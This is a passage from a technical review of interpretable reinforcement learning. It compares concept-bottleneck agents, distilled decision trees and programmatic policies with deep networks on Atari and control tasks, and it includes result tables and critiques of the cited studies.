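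Human pruning can also hurt performance. On Boxing, guidance lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0. The designers had removed the boxers' previous positions and the relations for speed and velocity, which probably left the agent unable to tell how its opponent was moving.

Pruning saves computation. Guided SCoBots trained for 7.6 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for deep networks and 12.5 for unguided SCoBots. On Seaquest, which has many objects, the unguided version took 25 hours, more than twice as long as the deep network. An object extractor that needs almost no computation also helped keep these times low.

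### Near-perfect objects and ready-made relations

The object extractor in these experiments, OCAtari, reads positions from the game's memory instead of finding objects in the image. Delfosse and colleagues call it "quasi-perfect". To imitate a more realistic extractor, they made it miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels in each direction. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as agents trained without it on every game except Kangaroo.

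The result is encouraging, but it applies to the small neural networks that read object lists, not to the trees distilled from them. A tree with sharp thresholds may react more strongly than a network to an error of a few pixels. Real extractors can also make systematic mistakes that random noise doesn't reproduce, such as repeatedly losing a small object against a particular background. Delfosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which an extractor trained without labels could replace OCAtari at test time, but performance fell.

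Another experiment removed the relations between objects and left only the properties of individual objects. The networks did noticeably worse on only one of the nine games, Seaquest, while the trees did worse on six. A network can work out the relations itself, but an ordinary tree needs a series of tests for each one. The human-written formulas therefore matter most to the trees, which are the readable version of the policy.

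### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In the SCoBots paper's most convincing result, Delfosse and colleagues inspected an unguided Pong tree and found that it largely ignored the ball. It chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's.

This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be more reliable as a signal.

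The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. A person could have continued without difficulty because the ball was still on the screen. The scores of both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep networks fell to about the level of random play, so the deep networks had evidently learned the same shortcut.

A single test in the tree exposed the problem, which heat maps of the deep networks had not shown. The heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play Pong.

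Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBots by removing the opponent from their list of objects and retraining them. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The agents had therefore not needed the shortcut to score well. Researchers who know about the shortcut could also hide the opponent while training an ordinary network, so the tree's main advantage was that it made the problem easy to find.

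### How many labels a concept policy needs

Zabounidis and colleagues' method for training a concept network requires the correct concept values for every state encountered during training, and there can be millions. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) needs labels for fewer states because its training loop selects which ones to label.

1. The agent plays with its current policy and randomly keeps a small share of the states it visits, between 2% and 10%. This avoids long runs of nearly identical frames.
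2. Several concept networks, trained on the labels so far, estimate the concepts in each of these states.
3. The method requests labels for the states on which the networks disagree most.
4. The policy's own concept network trains on all the labels collected so far.
5. That network is then held fixed while PPO trains the action network, and the loop starts again.

Repeating the loop matters because a better policy reaches different states. Early in training, a CartPole policy mostly encounters states where the pole is falling over, so labels collected only then would be of little help in learning to keep it balanced for long. Freezing the concept network in the last step also limits leakage, as does passing on only the most likely category for discrete concepts.

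Ye and colleagues tested the method with image inputs on five tasks. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key and open a door, and in DynamicObstacles, it must avoid moving balls. The returns in the table are fractions of the return PPO achieved when given the true concepts directly.

| Task | Labelled states | Return | Labelled states, full labelling | Return, full labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
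| CartPole from images | 500 | 1.00 | 4 million | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 4 million | 1.00 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 1 million | 0.97 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 15 million | 1.00 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 10 million | 1.00 |

The method matched full labelling with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labelled states. On CartPole, the choice of states made a large difference. The best of three simpler ways to choose 500 states to label gave a return of only 0.36. The number of labels mattered just as much, as the return was 0.28 with 300 labels and 0.77 with 400. On Pong, by contrast, even labelling the first 5,000 states the agent saw gave a return of 0.98.

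Ye and colleagues say these savings come "at no cost to performance". Their baseline is an agent that receives the true concepts, not an ordinary network trained on the images, so the comparison mostly leaves out any loss caused by the choice of concepts. This hardly matters for CartPole and Pong, where the baseline agent reached the maximum scores of 500 and 21. But on Boxing it scored 86, while the networks that Delfosse and colleagues trained scored 90 on v5 and 99.5 on v4. The training conditions differed, so these figures only hint at a possible loss.

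Each labelled state needs a value for every concept. Pong has seven concepts, so its 5,000 labelled states need 35,000 values. At five seconds per value, a person would need about 49 hours, compared with roughly 97,000 hours for full labelling. However, the "perfect human" labels came from the tasks' source code or from game memory, not from a person. A person would find it hard to judge some of Pong's concepts, such as how quickly the paddle's acceleration is changing.

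### Good returns with inaccurate concepts

An agent can earn a high return with inaccurate concepts. With only 1,000 labelled states, the Pong agent reached 99% of the maximum return even though 65% of its concept estimates were wrong. With 5,000 labels, the error rate was still 24%. An estimate counts as wrong unless it matches the exact category, and some concepts have hundreds of categories, so many of these errors may be small.

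The action network learns from the concept network's estimates instead of the true values, so it can adapt to consistent mistakes. If the concept network always places the ball three pixels too high, the action network can learn to aim three pixels lower, and the return doesn't suffer. A person who reads the concept would still get the wrong position. A comparison of concept policies should therefore report concept accuracy alongside the return.

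The Pong concepts describe the ball and the agent's own paddle but not the opponent's. The agent still reached the maximum score, which supports the finding from SCoBots that an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent. Leaving the opponent out from the start also rules out the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had to discover and remove.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Ye and colleagues also replaced the perfect labels with answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret images. They used the same numbers of labelled states.

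| Task | Return with GPT-4o labels | GPT-4o's labelling error |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 0.06 | 0.24 (mean squared error) |
| DoorKey | 0.83 | 30% wrong |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.88 | 13% wrong |
| Boxing | 0.22 | 82% wrong |
| Pong | 0.13 | 87% wrong |

The labels worked fairly well on the small grids, where each position has only a few possible values. They failed on the Atari games, which require exact pixel positions. On CartPole, GPT-4o estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle accurately, but made large errors on both velocities, which it had to infer by comparing frames. Adding labels didn't reliably help, because it also added errors. In DynamicObstacles, the return fell from 0.93 with 200 labels to 0.88 with 300.

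Newer models may well label these games more accurately, so the figures apply to GPT-4o more than to automatic labelling in general. People also had to choose the concepts and write detailed instructions for each task. Learning the concepts without labels would remove more of this work, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that such methods can't guarantee concepts that people understand.

Choosing the concepts may be harder than labelling them. *LICORICE* calls concept design for reinforcement learning an open challenge and notes that it can affect performance for reasons that aren't entirely clear. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that objects and distances are not enough for Ms Pacman, where the agent also needs to know how the maze's corridors connect. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), most work on concept bottlenecks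 assumes a single layer of concepts that are easy to perceive. A ball's position fits that assumption, but a long-term plan or an opponent's intention may not.

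## Decision-tree policies: how small a tree can match a network

Many concept policies still use a small network to turn the concepts into an action. A decision tree makes that step readable too, if the tree is small. Trees with 20 leaves or fewer often get about the same return as a network on simple control tasks. On simulated walking robots, trees with as many as a thousand leaves can lose half the return, and few people could read a tree that size.

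### Copying a trained network

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The teacher plays, and a standard algorithm such as CART fits a tree, the student, to the recorded states and actions. The recording contains only states that the teacher reaches. A good CartPole teacher keeps the pole almost upright, so the recording may include no example of a pole leaning eight degrees. If a few small mistakes by the student make the pole lean that far, the student may have no training data for that state.

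DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects examples from the states that the student itself reaches:

1. The teacher plays, and the method records each state with the teacher's action.
2. The method fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree plays, and the method records the states it reaches.
4. The teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each of these states.
5. The method adds these examples to the records, fits a new tree to all of them and returns to step 3.

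Behaviour cloning stops after step 2. Kohler and colleagues compared distilled policies in 2025 and found that DAgger produced better students than behaviour cloning on both classic control and MuJoCo tasks.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which changes how DAgger uses the records. Plain DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. VIPER gives each state a weight:

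weight = expected return after the teacher's action − expected return after the worst action

It then draws the tree's training examples in proportion to these weights. Suppose a CartPole teacher predicts 100 more points after its preferred push and 99 after the other when the pole is upright. When the pole is close to tipping, it predicts 90 after its preferred push and 5 after the other. The weights are 1 and 85, so the second state appears 85 times as often in the training examples, and more of the tree's limited number of questions are used to get it right.

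An example by Bastani and colleagues shows why a student policy's agreement with its teacher can poorly predict its return. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large reward through a side exit near the left end and a very slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing. One that always walks right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere.

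The weighting also gives a tighter bound on the student's loss than plain DAgger does. However, the proof assumes a learning algorithm with guarantees that no tree-learning algorithm has, so VIPER is a heuristic when used with trees.

### VIPER's trees

On Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched its teacher's perfect score of 21. The tree's inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, while the teacher's were pixels. A tree of yes/no questions that size has 385 leaves. On HalfCheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, and its teacher scored 4,189. In a version of CartPole where the cart must keep moving right, a tree with one question and two leaves achieved the maximum score of 200.

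Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. In a simplified Pong, where the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent, a 31-node tree earned the maximum return in all 50 test runs, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which it could lose. The researchers located the faulty region, added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the corrected version never loses. On Atari Pong, checking how far the inputs could change without changing the tree's action took under 3 seconds per state. A tool for networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour.

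It is less certain whether the weights make trees smaller. Bastani and colleagues needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect Pong score with plain DAgger, about ten times as many as with VIPER. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on the standard version of the game, trees of the same size scored about the same on average with or without the weights. They suggest that the difference may depend on how well the teacher estimates returns, on the kind of question the tree can ask, or on whether the designer limits its depth or its number of leaves.

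Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also found little difference between the two methods when trees were small. With at most eight questions per decision, VIPER's trees averaged 480 on the 500-step version of CartPole, and trees trained without the weights averaged 476. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but don't achieve the best possible return for their size.

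### Training a tree on the reward

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that distillation fails when no small tree can imitate the teacher well. A tree trained on the reward instead can learn a different strategy from the teacher's.

One approach is to train a soft tree, also called a differentiable tree. Each decision node in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability, so a state might go 70% left and 30% right. Every leaf contributes to the action in proportion to the probability of reaching it. Gradient descent can train a soft tree because the tree's output changes smoothly with its weights.

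Soft trees are hard to read. Marton and colleagues show one for CartPole whose first test combines all four inputs, with weights such as −1.14 and 0.94. To make such a tree readable, researchers convert each test into a yes/no test of one input, but this can make the policy much worse. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, conversion lowered the average return from 500 to 128 on CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum. The conversion caused these drops, so they don't show that a readable tree has to perform badly.

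*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) avoids the conversion from soft to hard questions. Its method, DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), starts with a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability. In each round, DTPO runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and uses a neural network to help estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected. It then calculates new action probabilities for the visited states, slightly higher for the actions that did well, and fits an entirely new tree to them. It keeps the new tree only if that tree improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of the trees it has tested with a single fixed action in each leaf.

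DTPO rebuilds the tree each time, so unlike methods that only add branches, it can undo a bad early question. But the new tree learns only from the latest batch of play, so the batch must be large enough to preserve what the previous tree had learned.

Vos and Verwer compared decision trees of at most 16 leaves, trained with DTPO and VIPER, with DQN and PPO networks on 17 tasks. A tree scored higher than both networks on four tasks: CartPole, a maze on slippery ice, a computer-repair task and Xor, a simple test of combining two inputs. With three training seeds, each of these leads was at most one standard error, so they are closer to ties than wins. On two other tasks, the best tree and the best network had the same rounded score. A network led on the remaining 11, often by a small margin.

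The trees also had more training data than the networks, which used 10 million steps each. DTPO used about 15 million, and VIPER slightly fewer, counting the steps used to train its teacher. VIPER's results depended heavily on that teacher. In Navigation3D, where the agent must cross a grid of dangerous cells, the DQN teacher and VIPER both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49 and PPO 53.

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary tree with PPO. The tree always chooses actions using yes/no questions about single inputs. When calculating how to adjust the tree, SYMPOL treats each answer as if it came from a smooth curve, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow. A change near the top of the tree can redirect whole branches and make training unstable, so SYMPOL gradually increases the number of steps it collects between updates to 128 times the starting number.

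SYMPOL directly trains the tree that people read, so it loses no performance in conversion. It matched the network's return of 500 on CartPole and came close to the network on Acrobot and MountainCarContinuous. On LunarLander, however, it averaged −57, while the network averaged 241. Since no conversion was involved, that gap must come from either the limits of small trees or the difficulty of finding a good one.

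SYMPOL also came within about 1% of the network's return on four of five MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves through small rooms with walls, doors and lava. On the fifth, crossing a gap in a lava field, it scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. Each score averages five training runs, so the difference may come from a single bad run by the network. Four successful runs and one complete failure would average almost exactly 0.76.

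*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats these results and argues that trees suit categorical inputs best. A tree can answer a question such as "is there lava ahead?" with one test, while a physical task often depends on how several continuous quantities combine.

### Questions that compare two inputs

INTERPRETER, the distillation method in Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper, builds trees that can test the difference between two inputs as well as each input alone. This removes the staircase problem in Pong. The method then writes the tree as a short Python program.

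INTERPRETER's 64-node trees, which took ready-made object lists as input, consistently matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. On Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders, as few as 16 nodes were enough to beat the teacher. No tree that tested only one input per node came close to the teachers' scores, even with many nodes. This fits with VIPER's Pong tree, which also tested one input per node and needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, although the two studies used different teachers and versions of the game.

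INTERPRETER also matched the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. In Tennis, even 64 nodes were not enough. A person then chose the most important split, which side of the net the player was on, and the method distilled a separate 32-node tree for each side. The combined policy did better than a single 64-node tree.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of inputs. Seaquest's object list has 172 numbers, which form 14,706 pairs. Many of these numbers never change, and removing them leaves 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the method ran out of memory on the games with the longest lists.

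A difference between two inputs can also be harder to interpret than the height difference in Pong. Kohler and colleagues distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize into a tree, and one question in the tree uses an amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting. The tree reproduces the expert's actions exactly, and an agronomist approved the inputs it relies on most, but a reader would struggle to say what that difference measures.

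The programs are easy to edit. In Seaquest, the agent earned points for shooting enemies and rarely brought rescued divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to a 32-node program to make the agent go up when it had a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, they replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in one condition. This removed, without retraining, the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found in SCoBots.

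Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of readable Pong policy and gave INTERPRETER the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. The study covered one game and people who already knew the field, so it doesn't show how well other readers would understand larger trees.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues (2025) distilled trained networks from a public library into weighted sums, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small networks. The paper lists tree sizes from 4 to 128 nodes, but its appendix gives a limit on leaves that is inconsistent with that range. The study produced about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control, 5,000 for MuJoCo robots and only 400 for Atari games with object lists.

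The students almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on MuJoCo and Atari they fell short on average, even with the best distillation method. This average includes the smallest students, such as four-node trees and networks with layers of two units, so the best tree might lose much less return than a typical small policy does.

Kohler and colleagues compared returns with two proxies for simulatability, computing time and program size, and found that no single design was best on every task. A tree offered the best combination of return and simulatability on Pong, and a small network did on LunarLander, whichever proxy they used. Simplicity even seemed to help on Pong, where only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game.

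However, "solved" is a lower standard than matching the teacher. The study counted HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points, while the HalfCheetah network that Ringer and Tokic used as a teacher averaged 8,898. If random play scores about zero, a tree that just reached the threshold would lose about 66% of that network's advantage over random play. For Pong, the threshold was 14 out of a possible 21.

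None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, even though the threshold was only 2,000 points, less than 5% of the human reference score. The cause could be the number of inputs (the object list has 180 numbers in this study), the 18 possible actions, a teacher that is hard to copy, or something missing from the object list. Kohler and colleagues (2024) note that an agent can't respond to a low oxygen level in Seaquest unless the list includes the oxygen bar. Each distillation method had only five repetitions per Atari game, so the Atari results are much less reliable than those for classic control.

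In the study, the number of state dimensions best predicted the two interpretability measures. The statistical model behind this finding didn't predict the return, so the finding doesn't show that interpretable policies lose more performance as the number of inputs grows. The relationship is also partly arithmetic, because a policy made of weighted sums needs one weight per input for each action. That is 8 weights for CartPole and 3,240 for Seaquest, whether or not Seaquest needs a more complicated strategy.

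### Pruning a large tree

Designers can grow a large tree and then prune it, rather than limit its size from the start. Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves and then tried three pruning methods. The most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, and runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return falls below a set limit, the method restores the batch, splits it in half, and tries removing each half separately.

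This check matters because a rarely visited node, such as one that handles the last moment before a crash, can be essential. Of the other two methods, one limits the tree's depth and the other stops splitting a node once nearly all its examples have the same action. Neither runs the policy to decide what to remove, and both did worse on most tasks.

The size of an unpruned tree is a poor guide to the size a task needs. Ringer and Tokic's CartPole tree needed only six leaves but grew far larger when its size was not limited. CART keeps adding splits to copy small details of the teacher's behaviour, whether or not those details affect the return.

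For the continuous version of LunarLander, where the agent can vary the engines' power, Ringer and Tokic report the return at many stages of pruning:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the one with 116. Pruning may have removed splits that hurt performance, but the difference may also be partly due to chance, because the returns at each stage varied by around 90 to 160 points. The 32-leaf tree's score of 206 is just above the threshold of 200 for solving the task.

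### Trees and networks side by side

The next table collects results from Bastani and colleagues, Vos and Verwer, Marton and colleagues, and Ringer and Tokic. "Distilled" refers to Ringer and Tokic's trees. The network is either the teacher or the best network in the same paper. The leaf counts for SYMPOL and for VIPER's Pong and HalfCheetah trees come from reported node counts. The table omits INTERPRETER because its main results are percentages of the teacher's score.

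| Task | Method | Leaves | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DTPO | up to 16 | 494 | 493 |
| CartPole | SYMPOL | about 20 | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCarContinuous | SYMPOL | about 12 | 94 | 95 |
| Acrobot | DTPO | up to 16 | −85 | −66 |
| Acrobot | SYMPOL | about 40 | −80 | −72 |
| Pendulum (two actions) | VIPER | up to 16 | −207 | −149 |
| Pendulum | SYMPOL | about 29 | −323 | −191 |
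| CartPole swing-up | VIPER | up to 16 | 444 | 599 |
| LunarLander | SYMPOL | about 28 | −57 | 241 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | Distilled, pruned | 32 | 206 | 262 |
| Pong | VIPER | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Swimmer | Distilled | up to 1,024 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | VIPER | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| HalfCheetah | Distilled | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Distilled | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |

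The two HalfCheetah results show how much the measured performance cost depends on the network being copied. If random play scores about zero, the cost is 0.04 for VIPER's tree and 0.44 for Ringer and Tokic's. Ringer and Tokic's tree earned about 1,000 points more with far fewer leaves, and its cost is higher only because the network it copied scored more than twice as high. INTERPRETER matched its network on HalfCheetah with 64 nodes, which is hard to reconcile with Ringer and Tokic's result because both studies copied networks trained with SAC. INTERPRETER's use of tests on pairs of inputs may account for part of the difference.

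The LunarLander rows suggest that SYMPOL failed there partly because its search missed better trees. A pruned tree of about the same size earned 206 points, though on the continuous version of the task, so small trees can probably land the craft fairly well. Walker2d is stronger evidence of a limit on small trees, because both Ringer and Tokic's method and INTERPRETER failed to match a network there. But Ringer and Tokic think a larger tree might do better. Mania and colleagues' weighted sums scored 4,205 on the same robot, so a readable tree may be a poor fit for walking even where a simple formula works.

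### When a matching tree is too large to read

Researchers disagree about how large a readable tree can be. Vos and Verwer describe a 29-node tree for CartPole swing-up as possibly too large to interpret completely, while Marton and colleagues call SYMPOL's trees, which average about 50 nodes, small and interpretable. Neither group tested whether people could interpret its trees.

A tree too large to read as a whole can still have readable parts. In the swing-up tree, Vos and Verwer found two branches that mirror each other, one for when the cart is too far left and one for when it is too far right. Marton and colleagues print a 59-node CartPole tree in which the top questions, about the pole's angle and angular velocity, largely determine the action. Many of the lower questions test the cart's position, which isn't necessary for a perfect score. Vos and Verwer reached a near-perfect score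 with only four leaves, so most of the larger tree is unnecessary, but a reader would still have to check it.

A decision tree needs many more leaves to reach a near-optimal return on harder tasks. In Vos and Verwer's tests, which counted the best of six training runs, it needed 8 leaves for a small ice maze and 16 for Pendulum. For CartPole swing-up, the paper gives 64 in one place and at least 128 in another.

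VIPER's Pong trees show the same pattern within one game. Bastani and colleagues needed 31 nodes to draw level with the opponent, 127 to score 20 and 769 to score 21. A patient person could follow any one decision in the largest tree, which takes at most 16 questions, but the whole tree contains 384. Stopping at 127 nodes would leave 63 questions. If random play scores about −21, the smaller tree would lose only 1/42, or about 0.02, of the range between random play and the largest tree's score.

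## Programmatic policies: limits of the language and limits of the search

A program can do arithmetic, so one line of code can replace hundreds of leaves in a decision tree. Programmatic policies still often score below deep networks. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the allowed language contains no good program or because the search failed to find one. A better search can recover the lost return only if the language contains a good program.

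One way to separate the limits of the language from those of the search is to keep the language the same and change the search. If the return rises, the search caused at least part of the earlier gap. A general-purpose language can explain a gap only if program size is also limited. Kohler and colleagues rewrote whole networks as plain Python, so Python can express any policy that a network can, and the claim that no good Python program exists can only mean that none is short enough to read.

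### A network that guides the search

In 2018, Verma and colleagues produced their driving programs with neurally directed program search (NDPS), a method that works in five steps.

1. A deep network learns to drive from the reward and becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher drives a lap, and the method records the sensor readings and the teacher's actions.
3. The method generates a pool of short programs that fit the sketch, adjusts their constants to imitate the teacher, and starts from the one that earns the highest reward on the track.
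4. The current program drives a lap, and the method adds the new readings to the records, along with the action the teacher would have taken at each one.
5. The method builds programs with a similar structure, picks the one whose actions are closest to the teacher's, and returns to step 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 serves the same purpose as DAgger for trees. Without it, the search found no program within 12 hours that could complete a lap on either track.

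The program below controls acceleration on Aalborg, the harder track. It is the published program with names spelled out and the repeated formula written once.

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 * (target - engine_speed)
             + 0.01 * (sum of target - engine_speed, last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous_engine_speed - engine_speed)
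```

The track position is 0 when the car is on the centre line. The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the centre. The last line reduces acceleration when the engine speed is already rising. A similar formula steers the car back towards the centre line. Together, the two formulas use only two of the 29 sensors.

The table compares the network with the NDPS programs and with programs from a version of the sketch that allowed no if-statements. Rewards are averages per time step.

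| Track | Measure | Network | NDPS program | No if-statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time | 54.3 s | 61.6 s | 61.6 s |
| CG-Speedway-1 | Reward | 118.4 | 115.3 | 115.3 |
| Aalborg | Lap time | 109.7 s | 158.9 s | 165.1 s |
| Aalborg | Reward | 71.2 | 54.9 | 52.8 |

The program's laps took 13% longer than the network's on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Both finished these races, but the network crashed on tracks it hadn't trained on, while the program completed them. The network also depended more on working sensors. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and the program after 1,976.

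These lap times don't show whether the language or the search limited performance. The search could use up to five nested if-statements with conditions that combined any of the sensors, but the Aalborg program has a single if-statement that tests one sensor. A program that slowed down for bends might have done better. The search may have missed such a program, or the sketch may have ruled it out by requiring a standard controller in every branch.

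A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. On three classic control tasks, Verma and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a program's constants, keeping everything else the same. One used a constraint solver to match the teacher's action in as many recorded states as possible. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which tries out constants and uses a statistical model of the results to choose which to try next. The performance losses in the table are approximate because they use each task's minimum score in place of the score from random play.

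| Task | Network | Solver | Bayesian | Cost, solver | Cost, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (200 steps) | 197.5 | 183.2 | 143.2 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| MountainCar | −84.7 | −108.1 | −143.9 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Acrobot | −63.2 | −84.2 | −127.2 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Changing how the search chose constants removed more than 60% of the performance loss on every task. The search probably caused some of the remaining loss too, at least on CartPole, where Vos and Verwer later balanced the pole almost perfectly with a four-leaf tree. This language can express such a tree as nested if-statements.

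NDPS keeps its teacher fixed, so the program may have to copy behaviour that the language can't express. PROPEL, a 2019 method by a team that included two of the same researchers, alternates between a network and a program. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPEL as using gradients to improve a policy in a larger space than the language allows, finding a program that imitates the improved policy, and repeating the process. The gradient steps avoid a direct search over programs, whose rewards vary irregularly. If each round changes the policy only a little, the next program also has less to imitate. But each conversion back into a program can lose some of the gain, so PROPEL can make the search easier without removing the limits of the language.

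### Evolving formulas for an industrial plant

Genetic programming searches without a teacher. It starts with random formulas, tests them, and builds the next generation mostly from the best by swapping parts between them and adjusting their constants. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) used a population of 1,000 formulas over 1,000 generations for their hardest task. They filled 30% of each generation with new random formulas because smaller and less varied populations often settled on poor solutions too early.

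That task, the Industrial Benchmark, simulates the noise and delayed effects of equipment such as gas turbines. The policy adjusts three settings at each step. The penalty is the resources consumed plus three times the wear on the equipment. A single reading has six numbers and doesn't show the full state, so the policy can use the last 30 readings, 180 numbers in all.

A bad policy could damage a real plant, so Hein and colleagues first trained neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system would respond. They tested the formulas on this learned model and trained a network policy on it for comparison. To measure complexity, they counted 1 for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, and more for other operations, up to 5 for an if-statement. The network policy scored 43,617, while the formulas could score at most 100.

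The network's penalty on the learned model was 165.5. In ten runs of genetic programming, the median result was worse, but one run produced a formula that did slightly better. On the simulator itself, formulas with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed the network. The researchers conclude that the network had exploited errors in the learned model, which the formulas, being simpler, were less able to do.

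The network policy in this comparison was small, with 20 units in the hidden layer for each setting. The researchers judged its score successful from their own experience, so a better-trained network might have won.

A second experiment is better evidence about the search. Hein and colleagues used the same kind of formulas but selected them by how closely they copied the network's actions, not by their penalty. Copying worked almost as well on MountainCar but failed badly on the Industrial Benchmark, even though the language contained formulas that beat the network there. A researcher who had tried only copying could easily have concluded that simple formulas can't control this system.

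The winning formulas also resembled each other. In every run, the formula for one of the settings, called shift, combined that setting's value from two to four steps earlier with the external demand on the system. When independent searches find the same relationship, an engineer has some reason to think it reflects the system rather than an accident of one run.

### Language models as the search procedure

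Earlier methods kept their languages small because the number of possible programs grows quickly. A language model can propose programs in ordinary Python because it has learned from a lot of human-written code which programs are likely to make sense.

1. The language model receives a description of the observations and actions and writes a Python function that chooses an action.
2. The function plays one or more episodes without further help from the language model.
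3. The system records the return and some of what happened.
4. The language model receives the code and these results, and writes a revised version.
5. The system keeps the best program so far and returns to step 2.

The result is ordinary code, so the agent doesn't need the language model while it plays. The language model is opaque, but people can read the code without understanding the model, just as they can read a human programmer's code without knowing how the programmer thinks.

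*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the details of the loop matter by comparing three ways of asking GPT-4o to revise a population of ten programs on LunarLander. FunSearch shows the model programs ordered from worse to better and asks it to continue. EoH uses five different instructions, such as combining two programs or changing one program's constants. EvoEngineer adds statistics about the episodes, descriptions of how the program failed, and hints about the task.

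| Method | Language-model calls | Average return | Episodes above 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO network | none | 214 | 60% |

All the programs were in Python, so the large differences between the first four rows come from the search. The longer run used about a million simulator steps, the same as PPO. The longer run's performance loss was 0.17, with random play scoring −200.

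Guo and colleagues emphasise that the program succeeded more often than the network, where success means a return of at least 200. That result is uncertain. They scored programs on ten episodes during the search, and in a test of that size, the difference between 60% and 70% would be one success. The longer run also has no error bar, while the results for the shorter runs are averages over five seeds. PPO used default settings, and the network that Marton and colleagues trained on this task averaged 241.

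The program's failures must have been severe. If 70% of episodes reached at least 200 points and the average was only 144, the other 30% averaged at most about 12. A possible cause appears in the published excerpt. When the craft is high above the ground, the program checks its falling speed before its tilt, and fires the main engine if it is falling too fast. A badly tilted craft would then push itself sideways instead of straightening up. The full program has extra rules that may prevent this. An engineer could find and test such a problem in the program within minutes, which would be impossible with the network's roughly 10,000 parameters.

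Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree scored higher than the program on a version of this task with continuous controls, and a Python program can express any such tree. The search therefore probably accounts for most of the remaining gap between the program and PPO.

### Python programs for Atari

In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to three Atari games using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. Each search had 20 rounds. The table gives scores and training times. The results for the two networks come from a public library.

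| Game | Program | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) |
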